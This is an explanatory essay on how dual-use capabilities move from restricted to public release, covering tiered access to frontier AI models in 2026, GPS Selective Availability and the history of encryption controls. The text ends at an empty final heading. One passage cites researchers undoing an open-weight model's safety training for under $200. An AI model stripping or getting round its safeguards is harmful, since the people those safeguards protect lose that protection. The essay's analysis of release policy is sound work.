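# How dual-use AI capabilities and safety tools move from restricted to public release

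## What is restricted, who restricts it, and what counts as release

A dual-use technology has protective or civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. The US Commerce Department writes export rules for such goods. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applies the term to any item with civil applications that can also be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Such technologies often start with the state or a few vetted users and reach the public later, sometimes with parts left out. Satellite navigation and strong encryption followed this path around the end of the twentieth century, and the most capable AI models began to follow it in 2026.

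In computer security, the same work can serve defense or attack. Someone who finds a browser flaw that lets a web page run commands on a visitor's machine can report it to the maker for repair, or can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Most of the work is the same either way, and defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had to classify these overlapping uses when it built monitors for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, sorts cyber requests into three classes. Looking for vulnerabilities is classed as dual use, because harmless requests are frequent. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use. Building computer worms is prohibited, because Anthropic expects almost nobody to have a benign reason for it.

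### Findings, tools, models and uses

Restricting "a capability" can mean withholding a finding, a tool, a whole model or one use of a model. How well the restriction holds depends a good deal on which of these is withheld.

Companies can restrict knowledge by withholding research findings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods. In July, Anthropic had described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a cut-down version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic probably treated these differently because they affected no system in use. Withholding a finding is a fairly weak restriction because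 others may discover the same thing. The December weaknesses lie in the mathematics, which anyone can study, and two companies working separately had both found some within a few months.

A tool is something a person can run, such as a scanner, a decryption program or an exploit. Anyone with a copy can use it without its maker's help. Some tools become less dangerous over time. For example, Anthropic tests its models by having them write exploits for flaws in Firefox 147, and these exploits threaten at most the people who have not installed Firefox 148.

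Restricting a model is much broader than restricting a single finding or tool, because a model can produce many of both on request, including ones its developer never thought of. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software.

A developer can also release a model to everyone and block only particular uses. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and Claude Fable 5 to any customer. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Later versions of Mythos and Fable keep the same access levels. Outside the blocked subjects, the two can perform almost equally well. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks,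 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

Blocking a use requires a way to recognise it. This is one job of safety infrastructure, which includes the tests, filters, monitors and detection tools that make a release safer or show whether it is safe. Keeping a finding secret requires very little of this infrastructure, because it depends mostly on people not disclosing the finding, whereas a model that anyone can query, but only for some purposes, relies on it heavily.

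### The steps of access

Earlier writing on AI release sorted systems mainly by technical form. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described how developers could let people use a system at arm's length, preferably through a cloud service, instead of giving them the software. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels from fully closed to fully open, drawing on releases from 2018 to 2022. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were serving their strongest models in the way Shevlane described, and the question under debate had become who gets access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, base their whole proposal on that question.

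Access widens in six steps, defined by who can use the system. The steps for named partners and verified users are both limited access, meaning that only those organisations or people can use the system. General release means that any customer can use the system through the developer's own service, which the developer can still change or switch off. Open weights means that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

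| Step | Who can use the system | What the holder can observe | Can the holder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | Staff | In principle, all use | Yes |
| Government testers | Agencies and institutes that evaluate models | Depends on the agreement | Access, yes; the testers keep what they learned |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer selects | Requests and answers, within the contract | Access, yes; the partners keep what they found or built |
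| Verified users | Applicants who pass a check | Requests and answers, within the contract | Yes, account by account |
| General release | Any customer | Requests and answers on its own service | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing on other people's machines | No |

The first step can be short. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely on 24 February 2026, and it announced the model six weeks later. At this stage, outsiders may not know that a system exists, as Solaiman points out.

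The two US government bodies that matter most for testing are the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic intelligence, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organisation, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners get them. A developer may see less of this testing than of a customer's ordinary work, because the order provides for a classified benchmark and officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

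About 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic checked their requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag possible misuse. It did not block flagged requests, so that trusted defenders could do work that resembles an attack. If Anthropic had cut off a partner's access, the partner would still have had any exploits and knowledge of flaws it had already obtained.

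Verified users apply for access, whereas partners are chosen by the developer. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and added tiers in April. The highest tier gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for security work. Approved users must still follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies. How much a developer can see at this stage of access depends partly on its contracts. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some security customers already had zero-retention agreements, which they can keep for Mythos 5.2 until a system is available to monitor data in the customer's own storage.

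After a general release, the developer no longer chooses its users but still controls the service. Toh and Jain write that a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, close accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 came back worldwide about two weeks later.

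None of those measures works on a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 in computing costs. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to the alleged military use of Meta's models, which their licence prohibited. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could let only credentialed researchers download the riskier models. Solaiman had already called such gating unreliable because a recipient can pass the file on, but granted that it creates some barrier. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

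A single system can be at two stages of release at once, as the Mythos and Fable pair is. OpenAI planned a similar release for its Astra model in September 2026, making the model broadly available but giving trusted testers the most powerful cyber abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The "release date" of such a model therefore applies only to some people and some uses.

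### Secrecy, export control and the developer's own decision

Under state classification, officials mark information as secret, and people with authorised access can face prosecution if they pass it on. Classification suits things that a government has made or bought. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that much of the world's most advanced code-breaking takes place at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, and that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified. Classification can hide even the existence of a capability, but it generally doesn't restrict an outsider who discovers the same thing independently.

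An export control is a legal limit on passing goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Under the "deemed exports" doctrine, a company can break the rules without sending anything across a border, for example by letting a foreign employee use a controlled model, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality, so the order shut out Americans as well. Only the government could lift the order, and the Commerce Department did so at the end of June.

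The remaining kind of restriction is a developer's own decision. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to. A company is free to reverse such a decision. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after judging a model of that class too dangerous for general use. The company said it had built new safeguards in the meantime, which was the condition it had set for wider access. Developers also have money at stake. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing quickly while persuading governments that their models were acceptably safe.

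Some restrictions fall between these kinds. Sobhan reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government also asked the leading companies to pause work on breaking encryption, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. A company that agrees to such a request has formally made its own decision, but since the June shutdown it has known what the government can do if it refuses.

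### From state to company, and back

In the older cases, the state had the technology first. The US armed forces built the satellite navigation system GPS, and intelligence agencies long dominated the study of codes, so the argument was about what civilians could have and when. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is by contrast built by companies, largely to sell, and the state asks to see it before release.

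Under agreements made before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409 added the NSA and the 30-day window. The government wants to use these models as well as inspect them. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

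The direction matters because whoever holds a technology first usually knows first what it can do. The US government already knew how accurate GPS was, but it learned of the companies' cryptographic findings because the companies reported them. The Congressional Research Service warns that under a voluntary scheme, a major developer may decline to take part, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

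The government may be stricter in practice than the text of the order suggests. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence for new models, yet VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names neither the models nor the officials behind the account, so it is unclear whether the government gave orders or made requests. Even strict American rules would have limited reach over models that foreign companies build and run abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their December statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

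## Removing a built-in limit: how accurate GPS reached civilians

The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide its own forces, and for most of the 1990s it deliberately gave everyone else a less accurate version. GPS satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite, and typically calculates its location from four such distances.

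Military receivers used an encrypted signal and civilian receivers an open one. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected the encrypted signal to be accurate to about 10 metres and the open one to about 100. Tests of the first satellites showed a smaller gap. In a report in the late 1970s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon first set the limit at 500 metres, then announced in June 1983 that it would be 100.

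It enforced this figure with Selective Availability, which it switched on in March 1990. The satellites' clocks were made slightly wrong by a constantly changing amount, which engineers called dither. The satellites could also broadcast slightly false positions for themselves. Both errors followed a code, so a military receiver with the right key could remove them. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* from 2000, the errors varied in a way that prevented civilians from quickly averaging them out while standing still.

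In the National Research Council's figures, the deliberate error typically shifted a measured distance by 24 metres, equivalent to a clock error of 80 billionths of a second. Natural errors, mostly from the upper atmosphere, came to about 8 metres. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was 25.3 metres, barely more than the deliberate error alone. The satellites' positions roughly double this error, and the usual 95% measure doubles it again, giving 101 metres. Without the deliberate error, the same calculation gives about 33 metres. While the limit lasted, removing the whole upper-atmosphere error would have improved civilian accuracy only from 101 metres to 97.

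Measurements in May 2000 showed a larger improvement than this calculation suggests. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, on the government's GPS website, reports that 95% of positions at a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, fell within 45.0 metres of the centre on the last full day of Selective Availability and within 6.3 metres two days later. Unlike most civilians, the station had equipment that corrected for the effects of the upper atmosphere. The government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that accuracy for ordinary users would improve from within 100 metres to within 20.

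### How a station at a known position cancels the error

Years before the government lifted the limit, civilians could get around it with differential GPS. A ground station at a precisely surveyed position calculates how far it should be from each satellite overhead, measures the same distance by GPS, and takes the difference as the error. It then broadcasts a correction for each satellite by radio. A nearby boat's receiver applies these corrections to its own measurements before calculating its position.

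Suppose the deliberate clock error adds 24 metres to every distance measured from one satellite, and the atmosphere adds another 6. The boat's receiver adds 2 metres of its own. These figures are illustrative and leave out errors in the receivers' clocks.

| | Station | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to the satellite | 20,200,000 m | 20,210,000 m |
| Deliberate error | +24 m | +24 m |
| Atmospheric error | +6 m | +6 m |
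| Receiver error | 0 m | +2 m |
| Measured distance | 20,200,030 m | 20,210,032 m |
| Correction from the station | −30 m | −30 m |
| Corrected distance | 20,200,000 m | 20,210,002 m |

The boat's error falls from 32 metres to 2. The station's operator doesn't need to break the military code, or even know how much of the 30 metres is deliberate, because the satellite sends the same false time to everyone. Differential GPS also removes most of the natural error, so it could be more accurate than ordinary GPS with the limit switched off.

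Corrections go out of date, and they become less accurate with distance from the station. With the limit on, the clock error kept changing, so stations had to send new corrections fast enough to keep up. The National Research Council calculated that with the limit off, a clock correction would stay accurate to 0.2 metres for about 22 minutes. A false satellite position is harder to correct because it affects receivers in different places differently. Even so, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999) put accuracy at half a metre close to a station, worsening by up to a metre for every 150 kilometres.

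The Pentagon knew about differential GPS but still thought the limit worth keeping. It argued that enemies were more likely to use the open signal, which took less effort and skill, and that US forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council's committee disagreed, calling the limit "a strategy that will ultimately fail". Commercial and government services already gave accuracies approaching one metre in most of the populated world. An enemy could install a small station in under an hour and hide it by broadcasting in short bursts at low power. Anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could probably do this. Russia was also completing GLONASS, a rival satellite system with no deliberate error. The committee did not claim that any enemy was already using differential GPS against the United States, but it thought the Pentagon should plan for it.

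The limit also hindered American troops. Six months after switching it on, the Pentagon set the deliberate error to zero for the Gulf War, and it did so again for the first operations in Haiti. The committee says this was because the armed forces did not have enough military receivers.

### From the 1983 offer to the 2007 decision

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later the White House (1983) said it was prepared to open GPS to civilian aircraft once the system was working, which it expected in 1988. The Pentagon had already announced in June that civilians would get 100-metre accuracy, and the White House did not promise anything better. Its statement was therefore more a public commitment to airlines than the start of civilian access.

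The White House made that promise in March 1996, in a presidential directive titled *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). The government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, while giving the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to keep the limit, with advice from the defence secretary and others. The directive also required the Pentagon to develop ways of stopping hostile use of GPS "without unduly disrupting or degrading civilian uses". The year before, the National Research Council had recommended moving faster by setting the error to zero at once, keeping the option of restoring it for three years, and then deactivating the feature permanently.

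The government lifted the limit in the first year of the review. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, described the process in the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000). In December 1998, he had asked the military's joint staff for a plan to end Selective Availability. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies spent 14 months on the plan, and in February 2000 they recommended removing the limit. Other departments and intelligence analysts reviewed the recommendation, and President Clinton approved it at the end of April. Late on 1 May, Washington time, the Air Force sent the satellites a software command. Reference stations from Antarctica to Siberia recorded the error disappearing within a minute or two, and nobody had to buy a new receiver.

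*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) gave transport safety, science and commerce as reasons, and said that threat assessments had found "minimal impact on national security". That finding is plausible because differential GPS was already widespread. The marginal risk of the release, meaning the harm it added beyond what available tools already allowed, was probably small from enemies with some technical skill. It was larger from people who could only buy a receiver and switch it on, because their error fell from about 100 metres to 20 or less.

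According to Money, the timing depended on whether US forces could deny GPS to an enemy in one region while leaving it working elsewhere. The Pentagon would not give up the general limit until it had built and tested a regional one, and the final convincing test came shortly before the February recommendation. As a possible example, Money said GPS could be denied in the Balkans without users in Berlin or Athens noticing. When reporters asked whether an international radio conference starting the next week or the approaching end of Clinton's term had influenced the date, Money said neither had.

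Money would not say how regional denial worked. It probably involved jamming the open signal, as the National Research Council had recommended, while US forces relied on their encrypted one. Jamming covers a smaller area than a worldwide limit, but it can be much more effective there. Under Selective Availability, an enemy still had 100-metre accuracy, or about one metre with a correction station, and could use GLONASS as before. A jammer can block all of these signals at once. It also blocks them for civilians in the same area. Official policy accepts this, since *Space Policy Directive 7* (2021), issued by the White House, promises to avoid undue disruption only outside an area of military or homeland security operations. Because the tests were secret, outsiders could not check the Pentagon's claim that the replacement worked.

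The replacement suited GPS because military operations happen in a particular place. Someone misusing an AI model could be anywhere, so classifiers that block only some uses have to recognise dangerous requests by their content, which is harder to test.

The government could also have reversed the switch-off by another command, because the satellites still carried Selective Availability. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave it an obvious occasion to do so. According to the website's page on *Selective Availability*, the board that managed GPS announced six days later that the limit had stayed off and the policy had not changed. In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, the board again committed itself to civilian service and said it could prevent hostile use within a theatre of operations.

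The Pentagon's ability to reverse the decision probably made it easier to take, but it also made the signal less attractive to others, such as foreign governments and airlines, who had to consider that Washington might degrade it again. A federal advisory board concluded in 2007 that keeping this ability created international mistrust just as alternatives to GPS were emerging, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In September of that year, President Bush accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said that this would remove "a source of uncertainty" for civil users. The decision applied to the next generation of satellites, GPS III, so the government gave up the option gradually as it replaced older ones.

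GPS was already valuable to civilians when the limit ended. According to the 2000 talking points, an estimated 4 million or more receivers were in use, and the market was worth an estimated $8 billion and projected to reach $16 billion by 2003. The industry had grown to that size with the limit in force, so these figures do not show how much growth came from lifting it. Some of the gains are easier to trace. With 100-metre errors, a car navigation system could be off by a block or two, and an ambulance dispatcher could not tell which side of a highway a caller was on. Smartphones are now typically accurate to within about 5 metres under open sky, and civilians who use correction services can get better accuracy than the military, according to the website's *GPS Accuracy* page.

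### The Coast Guard's correction network after the limit

The US government ran the country's best-known differential network. While the Pentagon was preparing to degrade the civilian signal, the Coast Guard was developing a way to correct it, because errors of 100 metres were too large for bringing ships into harbour or positioning buoys. The Coast Guard's coastal stations began service in January 1996 and became fully operational in March 1999, with errors under 10 metres.

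Besides getting around Selective Availability, the Coast Guard's network warned ships about faulty satellites. A faulty satellite could broadcast bad data for two to six hours before the GPS control centre corrected it or warned users. A Coast Guard station could detect the fault and tell ships to ignore that satellite. This safety role was one reason officials kept the network in 2000. Money expected people to build fewer correction systems now that the basic signal was better. At the same briefing, a transportation official said that the Coast Guard's system would continue and was expanding inland, where railways wanted it for train control.

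Fewer people used the expanded network than its planners had hoped. In August 2015 the government proposed closing 62 of the 84 operating stations. It received 168 comments, about a third of them from maritime users such as harbour pilots and dredging companies, who asked it to keep the coastal stations. The government closed 37 stations instead, most of them inland. The Federal Register notice *Nationwide Differential Global Positioning System (NDGPS)* (2016) lists several causes of the network's stagnation, including the end of Selective Availability, the lack of any rule requiring ships to carry the equipment, the scarcity of consumer receivers, improvements in GPS, and competition from correction systems that needed no second receiver.

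Two years later the Coast Guard decided to close the remaining 38 stations. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Discontinuance of the Nationwide Differential Global Positioning System (NDGPS)* (2018), modern receivers now met the harbour standard without help, and many ships already used the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which sends corrections by satellite. The Coast Guard could not justify the cost of upgrading its stations, which it no longer needed to position buoys. It switched off the last four, on the Great Lakes and the St. Lawrence Seaway, on 30 June 2020 (Maritime Executive, 2020).

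The network therefore outlasted the limit by twenty years. Lifting the limit removed one reason for having the network, but ships still needed accurate corrections and warnings about faulty satellites until other systems could provide them. The 2018 notice bases its case mainly on accuracy and says little about who would now give the warnings. Maritime Executive credits both the arrival of WAAS and better integrity in GPS itself, meaning its ability to warn users of faults. Safety tools can age in less orderly ways than this closure, which the Coast Guard announced two years ahead and carried out in stages. The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland gave similar notice. They had set up their own network while the Pentagon was degrading the signal, and after consulting users they decided to end it from 31 March 2022, according to Irish Lights' *2020-04 Differential Global Positioning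 System Discontinuation* (2020).

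## Ending controls that no longer hold: encryption from state secret to public standard

The Pentagon could limit the accuracy of civilian GPS because it owned the satellites. No government had comparable control over encryption, because a cipher is a set of mathematical steps for scrambling and unscrambling messages, and anyone who learns the steps can carry them out. This mattered little until the 1970s, since almost everyone who studied ciphers seriously worked for an intelligence agency. Over the next 25 years, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by reviewing research papers, promoting a chip to which it held a spare key, and refusing export licences. It had abandoned most of these efforts by 2000. In 2026 it began to restrict cryptography again, this time mainly out of concern about methods of breaking ciphers.

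### One discovery, made in secret and then in public

A traditional cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people must exchange a key safely before they can exchange messages. An army with thousands of radios has to deliver keys to all of them, and each delivery could be intercepted. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that exchanging secret keys beforehand was in principle unnecessary. He had read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories in which the person receiving a call protects it by adding noise to the line and then subtracting it. Only the receiver knows the noise, so the caller needs no secret. Ellis thought written messages could be protected in a similar way, but he had no mathematical method for doing it. Clifford Cocks, who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm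 Williamson found another soon afterwards.

The technique, now called public-key encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose a receiver chooses two small primes, 3 and 11, which multiply to 33. She publishes 33 and a second number, 3, and keeps a private number, 7, which she worked out from the two primes. Someone who wants to send her the number 4 cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who splits 33 into 3 and 11 can also work out the private number and read the message. In real use the published product typically has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split one.

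GCHQ classified the work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method in the example above, which was essentially Cocks's and became known as RSA after their initials. None of the five knew of the British work.

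GCHQ disclosed its papers only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Its secrecy had kept the method from the public for about four years, and for the next twenty it mostly hid who had discovered it first.

### Asking researchers to submit their papers

The NSA saw the new academic work as a threat to its code-breaking, but it had little power over people who had never held a security clearance. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its conferences and journals might be breaking arms-export law. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen. Hellman still took part in a conference that October, and presented two students' papers himself to reduce the students' legal risk. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in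 Wisconsin, was trying to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after his university protested.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and lawyers, including the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would announce what kinds of work it wanted to see, and authors would send it their papers before publication. It could ask them to change or withhold a paper. If an author objected, an advisory committee would review the dispute, but the author could still publish regardless of the committee's conclusion. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought the effort unnecessary and likely to discourage research that banks and other civilian users of computers needed.

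The NSA ran the scheme, and some authors took part. Others ignored it, and an annual public conference on cryptography that started in 1981 grew quickly. A paper could get out even when an employer cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but copies had already gone to outside readers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

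An earlier request to a single company had worked much better. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and which banks then took up. In 1974 the IBM team had found a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. It stayed secret for about 16 years, partly because so few people were then looking for such attacks, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered and published it in 1990. Because of the secrecy, IBM could not explain why it had designed parts of DES as it had, and many researchers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

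### The arithmetic of key length

DES had a different weakness, a short key, which was visible from the start. The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every possible key. A key of *n* bits (binary digits) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's. DES keys had 56 bits, a length that IBM had accepted with the NSA's encouragement. Diffie and Hellman objected in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford.

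The limit on key length was even lower for exported software. US law treated encryption as a munition, and from 1992 the State Department gave quick approval to mass-market software only if its keys had at most 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser. The export version created a 128-bit key and then sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, leaving 40 for an attacker to guess.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000. It had more than 1,500 custom chips, each testing about 60 million keys a second, so together they tested about 90 billion a second. At that rate, the machine could try all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so trying all of them would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

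| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try all at 90 billion a second | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds | US export limit from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days | DES |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years | Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | Shortest key in AES, which replaced DES |

On average, an attacker has to try half the possible keys to find the right one. The EFF had tried only about a quarter when it won a public contest to break a DES message, which took it 56 hours.

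The export limit served a purpose as long as the NSA could search 40-bit keys and hardly anyone else could. That was no longer true by August 1995, when a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. From then on, the limit exposed foreign customers to students and criminals as well as to the NSA. It also exposed the many Americans who used the export version, which was easier to download. In January 1996 seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie and Rivest, recommended at least 75 bits for new systems, and 90 for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

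Better hardware would eventually have defeated any fixed limit on key length. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, attackers can break keys one bit longer for the same price each time, so closing the 16-bit gap between the export limit and DES takes 24 years. To keep reading foreign messages without exposing them to everyone else, a government would have had to keep raising the limit to just below what it could break, which would have revealed its abilities.

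### Clipper, and a spare key for the police

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give the public stronger encryption that the police could still decrypt. The chip was meant mainly for telephones and used an NSA cipher called Skipjack with 80-bit keys. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the manufacturer split into two halves, each kept by a different government agency.

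At the start of a call, the Clipper chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit key encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to confirm that the field was genuine. Police listening to the call would decrypt the field with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number. With legal authority for the wiretap, they could then get the two halves of the chip's permanent key and use them to recover the call's key.

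Skipjack was classified, so outsiders could not examine it. The government invited five cryptographers to review it privately, and in July 1993 they reported that they had found no shortcut for breaking it. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than DES keys. Assuming that the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the reviewers calculated that it would take 36 years, until 2029, before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

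The important weakness was the access field's 16-bit checksum, which a random false field would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user of a related government encryption card could find an acceptable false field in about 42 minutes on average. The user would then have the full strength of Skipjack, and the police could not recover the key.

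Few people bought Clipper phones. The scheme was voluntary, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product whose keys the US government held. Anyone who wanted to avoid police surveillance could use other encryption, such as PGP, a free program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, largely because the Defense Department wanted to run the cipher in ordinary software. While Skipjack was secret, the department could use it only in tamper-resistant hardware. Within months of its release, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The full cipher remained unbroken, but its security margin was much thinner than the 1993 review had suggested. The five reviewers had worked for a few weeks, with limited time to devise original attacks, and publication opened the cipher to specialists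 in finding them.

### From arms licence to notification

The export rules were hard to apply to encryption programs because people could print them. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a textbook containing encryption programs could leave the country freely, but that a floppy disk with the same programs needed an arms licence. PGP's supporters later exported its source code by printing it in books and scanning the pages abroad.

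Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 with the EFF's support. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint, were free of export control, but the State Department classified Snuffle as a munition. Bernstein would have needed a licence to post it where foreigners could read it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it let officials block publication in advance without firm standards or prompt review by a court. The appeals court then withdrew this opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein never got a binding appeals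 ruling.

The government loosened the rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped this condition in late 1998, a few months after the EFF showed that 56 bits were no longer safe. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review. People who published source code openly only had to tell the government where it was. Exports to some governments and to embargoed countries remained restricted.

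It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The Bernstein case threatened the licensing of source code but mattered less for finished products. American companies were also losing sales, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. As with GPS, lifting the limit now added little risk from any adversary able to buy a foreign product. The NSA still lost something, because ordinary foreigners who had never sought out strong encryption would now get it by default.

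### Replacing DES by open competition

DES also needed a successor. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entries had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits and be free for everyone to use. NIST published fifteen designs in 1998. For two years their designers and other cryptographers tried to break them, and each team had a motive to find faults in its rivals' work. NIST cut the list to five in 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the standard in November 2001, and NIST withdrew DES in 2005.

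The NSA advised NIST on the finalists but did not design the winner, a foreign cipher whose full design was public. In 2003 the government approved the cipher, now called AES, for top-secret information, provided that agencies used one of the two longer key lengths and NSA-approved equipment. Thirty years earlier, it had treated serious cryptography as a matter for the government alone.

### What is public about the 2026 findings

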